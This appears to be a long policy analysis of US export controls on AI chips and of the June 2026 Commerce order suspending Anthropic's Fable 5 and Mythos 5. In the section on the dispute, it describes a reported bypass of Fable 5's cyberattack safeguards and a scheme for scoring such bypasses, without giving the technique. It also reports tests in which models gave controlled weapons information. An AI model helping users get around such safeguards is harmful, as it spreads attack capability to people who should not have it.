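The older control lists do not cover most general-purpose models, so the United States has concentrated on the chips that train and run them. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell the most advanced ones to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave BIS authority over most of the world's purchases of advanced chips, the security of many data centres that would hold them, and the weights of the most powerful closed models. This is the closest any country has come to combining the three kinds of control in a general rule. The Trump administration refused to enforce the rule and repealed it in November 2026.

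### Few sellers and a long legal reach

Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors.

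Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also require a licence for an item made entirely abroad if it is made using American designs, software or machines. In December 2024 BIS extended this to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that every such machine does. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rule affects virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. Washington can now forbid a Korean company's sale to China on its own, without the agreement among members that CoCom required.

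The United States has still wanted its allies to adopt matching rules, since their officials can stop a shipment before it leaves the factory. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept extreme-ultraviolet machines from China, added advanced deep-ultraviolet machines to its controls that September. The United States then expanded its own equipment list, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The December 2024 rule exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. An ally could therefore keep control of its own licensing by adopting rules that the United States thought strict enough.

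### Which chips and machines need a licence

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted chips but had slower links, and Chinese companies bought them legally for about a year.

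| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test stops a manufacturer from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones that each pass. Sellers of somewhat weaker chips had to notify BIS first, and for low-density chips this requirement began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold. In April 2025 the Trump administration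 told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant the licences.

The 2022 rule was aimed at China. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement for chips to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries. It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military. But the requirement depends on the chip and the buyer's home country rather than the use, so a commercial developer in Shanghai faces the same test as an army laboratory.

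The 2022 rule restricted chip factories in China that could make processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, working memory at 18 nanometres or finer, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. Americans also needed a licence to help such a factory, even with foreign equipment. The December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign buyers that need special permission. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the privilege that had let a few foreign chipmakers equip their Chinese factories without licences. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) says the bureau would license what these factories needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade.

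The penalties can be large, but they come late. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. In 2021 and 2022 it had sent machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the US Entity List without a licence. By the time of the penalty, the machines could have been in use for several years.

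### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

By 2024 Chinese companies could rent AI chips in countries with few controls instead of buying them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly equal to Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

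The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers the US government trusted. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| | Chips | Weights of the controlled models |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for companies based there | No licence for companies based there |
| Tier 2: most other countries | Quotas, with exceptions for small orders and approved operators | Licence, normally refused |
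| Tier 3: China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

The basic quota for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, about 1,700 H100 chips, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. The company in Kuala Lumpur could therefore have bought its 1,000 H200 chips (which have the same TPP as H100s) under this exception, which was meant for universities and small businesses.

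Larger projects needed an approved operator. A company based in a Tier 2 country could apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100 chips by the end of 2027. A company based in the United States or another Tier 1 country could become a "universal validated end user" and build in many countries under a single approval. It had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million chips could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and a total of 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries, with at least 500,000 in the United States.

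Approved operators had to keep meeting strict cybersecurity standards, guarding the buildings, vetting staff and reporting to BIS long after the chips arrived. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the baseline security duties would have applied from 15 January 2026, eight months after most of the other requirements.

The rule's threshold for controlling closed models' weights was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. The scope of the US control therefore depended partly on Chinese laboratories, because any strong open-weight model they released could exempt some American models.

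A single office, BIS, would thus have decided where the chips and weights went and under what security an approved operator could keep them. Whether this made BIS a single control body depends on how broadly access control is defined. The rule governed who could access the machines and the weight files, but not who could query a hosted model. The rule was also not a nonproliferation regime in the sense of an agreement among states, because other governments had no vote on their tier and could only negotiate for better terms.

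### For and against the rule

The case for the rule is that a company can use chips without owning them. If BIS requires licenses only for shipments to China, a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia, and if BIS then adds Malaysia, the company can use chips in Brazil. A worldwide rule removes the reason to move. It also gives buyers a reason to comply, since Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an aim of ensuring access to the best models and large clusters for destinations that accept safety and security conditions. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' bargain. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a further aim of keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

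President Trump's Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation. The rule was complex, since a large cloud company would have had to track its worldwide shares of computing power alongside allowances for individual countries. Critics also feared that countries that couldn't get American chips would buy Chinese ones. In 2025 China could hardly make enough chips for itself, so this was mostly a fear about the future, but a quota lasting until 2027 would have given governments time to look for another supplier.

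The tiers were the most diplomatically damaging part of the rule. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, so the rule divided the EU's single market. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the same tier as countries with no defence ties to Washington. US officials had some reason to fear diversion through countries with weak customs enforcement, but that does not explain why Portugal had a quota when Spain had none. A system based on each data centre's security could have avoided much of this dispute, but it would have required many more inspections.

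### Withdrawn, unenforced or repealed?

Accounts of the rule's end contradict one another because Commerce announced the repeal 18 months before completing it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce published a press release with a headline announcing the rule's rescission. In the text, Commerce said that BIS would later publish a replacement rule and a regulation formalising the rescission, and that officials had orders not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime.

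GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found two versions of this press release. The web page said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated the day before said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that "initiated" was correct and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

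In its decision of 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore warned clients that no legally valid action exempted them from complying. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access to chips.

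The Diffusion Rule was law from January 2025 to November 2026, but the government never enforced it. Companies that ignored it relied on a press release. The earlier controls on China and some 40 other destinations stayed in force throughout, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out. Dropping the Diffusion Rule therefore did not by itself allow the best chips to be sold to China.

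### Chips for China and deals with individual countries

President Trump partly opened that market in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also caps sales to China at half the volume of the same product sold in the United States. The H200 has more than three times the TPP that required a licence in 2022, and nearly seven times that of the H20.

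For other countries, negotiation has partly replaced the tiers. The Diffusion Rule had placed the United Arab Emirates in Tier 2. In July 2026 BIS let the country's government and certain companies receive advanced chips there without a licence, citing the country's military support and its promise to match its investments at home with investments in American data centres. A deal like this is quicker than a worldwide rule and easier to fit to one partner. But because access depends partly on investment and military support, the deal gives other governments little guidance on how to qualify by making their data centres safer.

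Trade bargaining has also weakened the controls on Chinese companies. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, because a listed company could otherwise buy through a subsidiary. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that BIS suspended the rule in November after trade talks with China. BIS extended the suspension a year later.

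The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses the main concern behind the Diffusion Rule, Chinese use of chips in third countries, without that rule's quotas or approved operators. It can require a new licence for chips already installed if the data centre starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale, and operators already doing so had 90 days to get one. BIS also declared that its 2023 rule had always covered chips bought abroad mainly to serve a Chinese company remotely, and asked violators to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a ban that the industry learned of three years late. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule, because BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed.

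### Finding the chips after delivery

All these rules depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. BIS can send an officer to check, but it has few officers abroad and a server is easy to move. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Suppose a server in Singapore signals the chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 750 km from the server, which rules out mainland China. A late reply is inconclusive, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip must hold a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap device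 in Malaysia to reply in its place. Belfield therefore suggests that auditors visit data centres to check for tampering.

Governments can also ask data centres about their chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then spot a data centre that declares few chips but uses a lot of electricity.

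### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the day before BIS released the remote-access rule, the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, along with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The nine partners belong to Pax Silica, a larger group that the State Department started in December 2025. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text, which uses "super intelligence" for AI and explains in a footnote that some participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence.

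The declaration defines "sensitive technologies" to include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Its definition of "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories call protecting both "a shared endeavor" and promise working groups. The State Department proposed five subjects for these groups, including supply-chain cooperation and security.

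The accord contains no control list, licensing duty, inspection or penalty. Each government keeps its own policies, and the text provides only for cooperation in enforcing them, so the accord is looser than the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on a list. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* (Bean) supports the wider group but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. A working group could in time draft a common list, and with Russia and China absent, no government hostile to the project could veto it. But the Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among the first signatories. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that it was expected to sign the following week, with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

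Washington did not treat the supply chain accord's signatories equally either, which gave Singapore, the Emirates and Israel reasons to complain. Under the remote-access rule, Singapore is one of five countries that newly need licences for advanced chips, and the Emirates need them too, except for approved parties. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two trusted categories. Outside the accord, China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

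### Have the controls worked?

Many AI chips are smuggled past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because researchers have to guess at the undetected trade from court cases, press investigations and sellers' boasts. In December 2025 US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Such a case proves that large shipments are possible but is little help in estimating the total. These figures exclude rented chips, so they understate how much American computing power Chinese companies could use.

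China's chip output is a better measure of what the equipment controls have done. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, but independent estimates also put China far behind. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis published that December put Huawei's 2025 output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power and projected that the share would fall to 2 percent by 2027. The projection is less certain than the 2025 estimate because a breakthrough in Chinese memory or lithography would change it.

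Taiwan's TSMC unknowingly made more than two million of the main components for some of Huawei's chips because an intermediary placed the orders, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check their customers more closely.

The United States also has much more installed computing power than China. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and may understate China's share because Chinese owners have good reason to hide their machines. American companies were spending far more on data centres, so they would have led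 even without export controls.

The gap in model quality is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the 2022 rule. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. This suggests that the controls hurt, but that a capable team could do a great deal with the chips it could still get.

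A small gap between American and Chinese models does not show that the chip controls failed, because better algorithms and distillation both help a follower catch up with less computing power. Computing power also determines how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and a test of one model measures neither. However, nobody knows what Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited chips, and Beijing has also reduced imports by pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. The controls have probably limited the amount of AI that China can run more than they have delayed its best models. The delay, which so far amounts to months, matters more for a policy meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

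## The 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5: export control used as access control

Chip controls affect AI models only indirectly, by limiting the machines that can train and run them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department controlled two models directly, ordering Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. Until then, a single department decided both where the two models could go and who could use them. Commerce relied on a law that covers exports, and lawyers still disagree about whether using a model counts as an export.

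### From limited release to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had already been restricting access on its own. In April 2026 it judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Mondaq, it let the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies test the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

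On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

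Anthropic had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that about a day of hurried exchanges followed. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the Mondaq article reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

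On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four. The company will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and will tell officials promptly about serious bypasses and misuse. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.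 Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing. The company had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### The dispute over the bypass

Commerce's letter gave no details of its security concern. The fullest public account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only after the company refused.

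In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless explains that if officials believe foreign users can reach dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical questions afterwards. This reasoning has some merit, because customers can recover from two weeks without a model, but nobody can take back an attack tool once it has spread.

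Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed nothing unique to its new model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow bypass, no frontier developer could release anything. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models could produce the same results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 denied attackers very little.

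On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. This includes its report that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The quick reversal could mean that officials had overreacted or that the new classifier fixed a real problem, so it does not settle the matter either.

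The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models. A federal judge has since called the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Rasser argues that the case for reform does not depend on whether the June order was retaliation. The government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim, so it took Amazon's word over Anthropic's. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers, so that officials would have options between doing nothing and shutting a model down.

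Such an agency would need a measure of how bad a bypass is, and none exists. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

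By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first of these, because weaker models could do the same. A government worried about an attack on a power grid might weight the scores differently from a company losing money while its model is off.

### How a nationality rule became a total shutdown

The June order applied to any "foreign person", which in export law means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any organisation incorporated outside the United States. American users, whom the order did not mention, also lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time whether a user was a foreign person.

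An internet address gives at best a rough location, can be faked, and doesn't show citizenship. The order counted a French student in Boston as foreign, but not an American tourist in Paris. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, so the host may know its business customer but not the person using the model.

Anthropic also could not safely make a best guess. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for a mistake it did not intend. If 100 million foreign users tried to log in and a new identity check stopped 99 percent of them, one million would still get through, and each could be a violation.

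The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept researchers from working on the problem the government wanted them to fix.

Commerce's second letter avoided the identity problem by naming organisations instead of people. Reddie quotes the exemption, which covered the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's foreign national employees. This in effect left the vetting to employers, who have seen their workers' papers and can watch what they do. American pathogen rules also start with the institution, but the FBI then checks each scientist. Vetting by employers can work for a limited number of power companies and software firms, but not for the general public, who have no employer to vouch for what they do at home.

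A body that controlled access by nationality would therefore have to check a passport or similar document for every user, or rely on others to do so. Anthropic has moved toward this by changing its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. But a passport does not show whom its holder works for, and an American can sell access to a foreign intelligence service.

There are better tools than export controls for managing staff access. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, including personnel vetting. The article argues for published, risk-based vetting instead of exclusion by nationality. It also relays a report that officials considered barring foreign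 employees from frontier models altogether, but left this out of the June executive order after the industry objected.

The shutdown helped competitors. Lawfare describes how the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 almost at once and promoted it as free of borders. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". These models could appeal even to customers who did not think they were as good as Fable 5 but worried that an American model might suddenly become unavailable again.

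### Was using the models an export?

Commerce cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

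The second power fits the order badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that fears about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could do. But the law firm finds no precedent for using those fears to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The emerging-technology power looks more suitable because it does not depend on a short list of countries, but Commerce can use it only if there was a technology to control and an export of it.

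#### The model as technology

Rozenshtein observes that a model's weights are the easiest part to treat as "technology", which export law ties to making or using some other item. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would reach only the foreign employees who handle them. Commerce instead named whole models, which it had never done before, and did not say which other items they were needed for. Its position has since weakened, if anything, because the November rule deleted the control-list entry for weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

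BIS could still fill the gap by describing the dangerous capabilities in technical terms and placing them in a temporary category in the export regulations for new items, as Mayer Brown suggests. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered, which other developers cannot learn from a confidential letter to one company.

#### Access as release

For a foreign user inside the United States, Commerce also has to show a "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A user who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but doesn't see the weights, architecture or code.

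Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the same conclusion for users abroad. According to Mayer Brown's summary of BIS's approach, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years. BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026, when Commerce had been enforcing the opposite view against Anthropic for more than two weeks.

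The November rule on remote access departs only partly from this advice, because it still licenses the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when remote access to a data centre is used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. The rule may therefore cover some hosted models that run on chips abroad. It does not cover a model on a server in Virginia, because the chip has not been exported.

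#### The distillation argument

Commerce's best answer may be that a user who asks enough questions can copy the technology through distillation, which would make access a slow form of release.

Harvard Law Review replies by comparing model access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. If sharing object code is not a release despite that possibility, giving access to a model should not be a release just because the model could be distilled. The comparison is strong for users inside the United States but weaker for those outside, because the exclusion applies to deemed exports and not to software sent abroad.

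The distillation argument is also too broad. A student who asks Fable 5 for help with an essay is not distilling the model, and if the possibility of distillation were enough to require an export licence, every hosted model would need one. The argument would make more sense as a reason to control bulk use.

#### Single answers as technology

Another theory avoids the problem of release. If a model's answer contains controlled information, such as how to build part of a missile guidance system, the company running the model has plainly sent that information to the user. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case in detail. It reports that the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no attempt to bypass safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled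 military data in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

The usual exemption for published information would not always cover a model's answers, because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and it gives that guidance to one person rather than to the public. The article also argues that the developer counts as the exporter, even when a user tricked the model into answering.

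This is a sound basis for penalising a company over a particular answer or for writing rules about particular subjects, but it is a poor defence of the June order, which named no answers and no controlled items. Answers that the model has not yet given are at most "potential access", which BIS has said is not a release. The agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on outputs when the Just Security article appeared. The article proposes a modest remedy, with strict expectations for the most dangerous subjects and looser ones elsewhere.

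#### The court case and the bill in Congress

A lawsuit over the order ended without a ruling on whether access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other statutes, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from control. Legion dropped the case once it could use the model again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

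A bill in Congress would resolve the question, at least in part. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

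The bill would remove the need to call access a release, but Commerce would still have to make a model a controlled item. The sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent chips, but the definition is not limited to chips.

The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* does not name this one among them. In June Commerce had acted as though it could already control remote access, although the House had thought in January that this required a new law. The June order was probably unlawful at least as it applied to ordinary users inside the United States, where Commerce needed a release and could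 point to none. But Commerce could still send another company the same kind of letter, and that company might also find it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

### Vetted access after the order

OpenAI negotiated before it received any such letter. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, it announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, reports that the restricted phase for GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks and suspects that the laboratories went along because resisting would have hurt them more.

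The government also gained partial control over Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme for its most capable models. Anthropic chose the partners itself in April, but after 26 June it could give Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved. At the end of June it was still working with officials to restore access for the other partners, including those abroad.

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review framework. They finalised it in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House was still keeping it secret in September. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could still only list questions about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Outsiders did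 not know for certain which models it covered, who could read it, or whether a participating company could still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

What the public does know comes mostly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an account from three people who spoke to Axios. On this account:

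1. A developer submits a closed model with capabilities that could threaten national security. Open-weight models are exempt.
2. The company hosts the model in a secure environment, and officials from several parts of the government can use it.
3. For 30 days the officials run classified tests, while the company's own employees can make only limited use of the model.

The exemption excludes open-weight models from review, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. The review is therefore most thorough for closed models, where mistakes are easiest to correct because the host can delay the release or switch the model off later. The government's hesitation to review open-weight models would be understandable, since American controls on published encryption code fared badly in court.

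The framework is legally voluntary. Conner's title calls it a de facto licensing system, which seems fair as long as Commerce can respond to a refusal to take part with another "is informed" letter. De Mooy accepts that governments should review such models before release but wants the threshold made public. Under the old encryption rules, the government published the key length at which a licence became necessary but kept its codebreaking methods secret. Officials could do the same with a list of hacking abilities that would trigger a review.

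On 29 September the White House added a lighter arrangement. Six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The president called it self-policing. Neither the accord nor the executive order sets a common rule on which customers a company may serve, a gap that had already appeared in Singapore.

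### Chinese subsidiaries and distillation

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the sales were legal because the Pentagon's list restricts military purchasing, and export law did not stop a listed company's subsidiary from using an American model.

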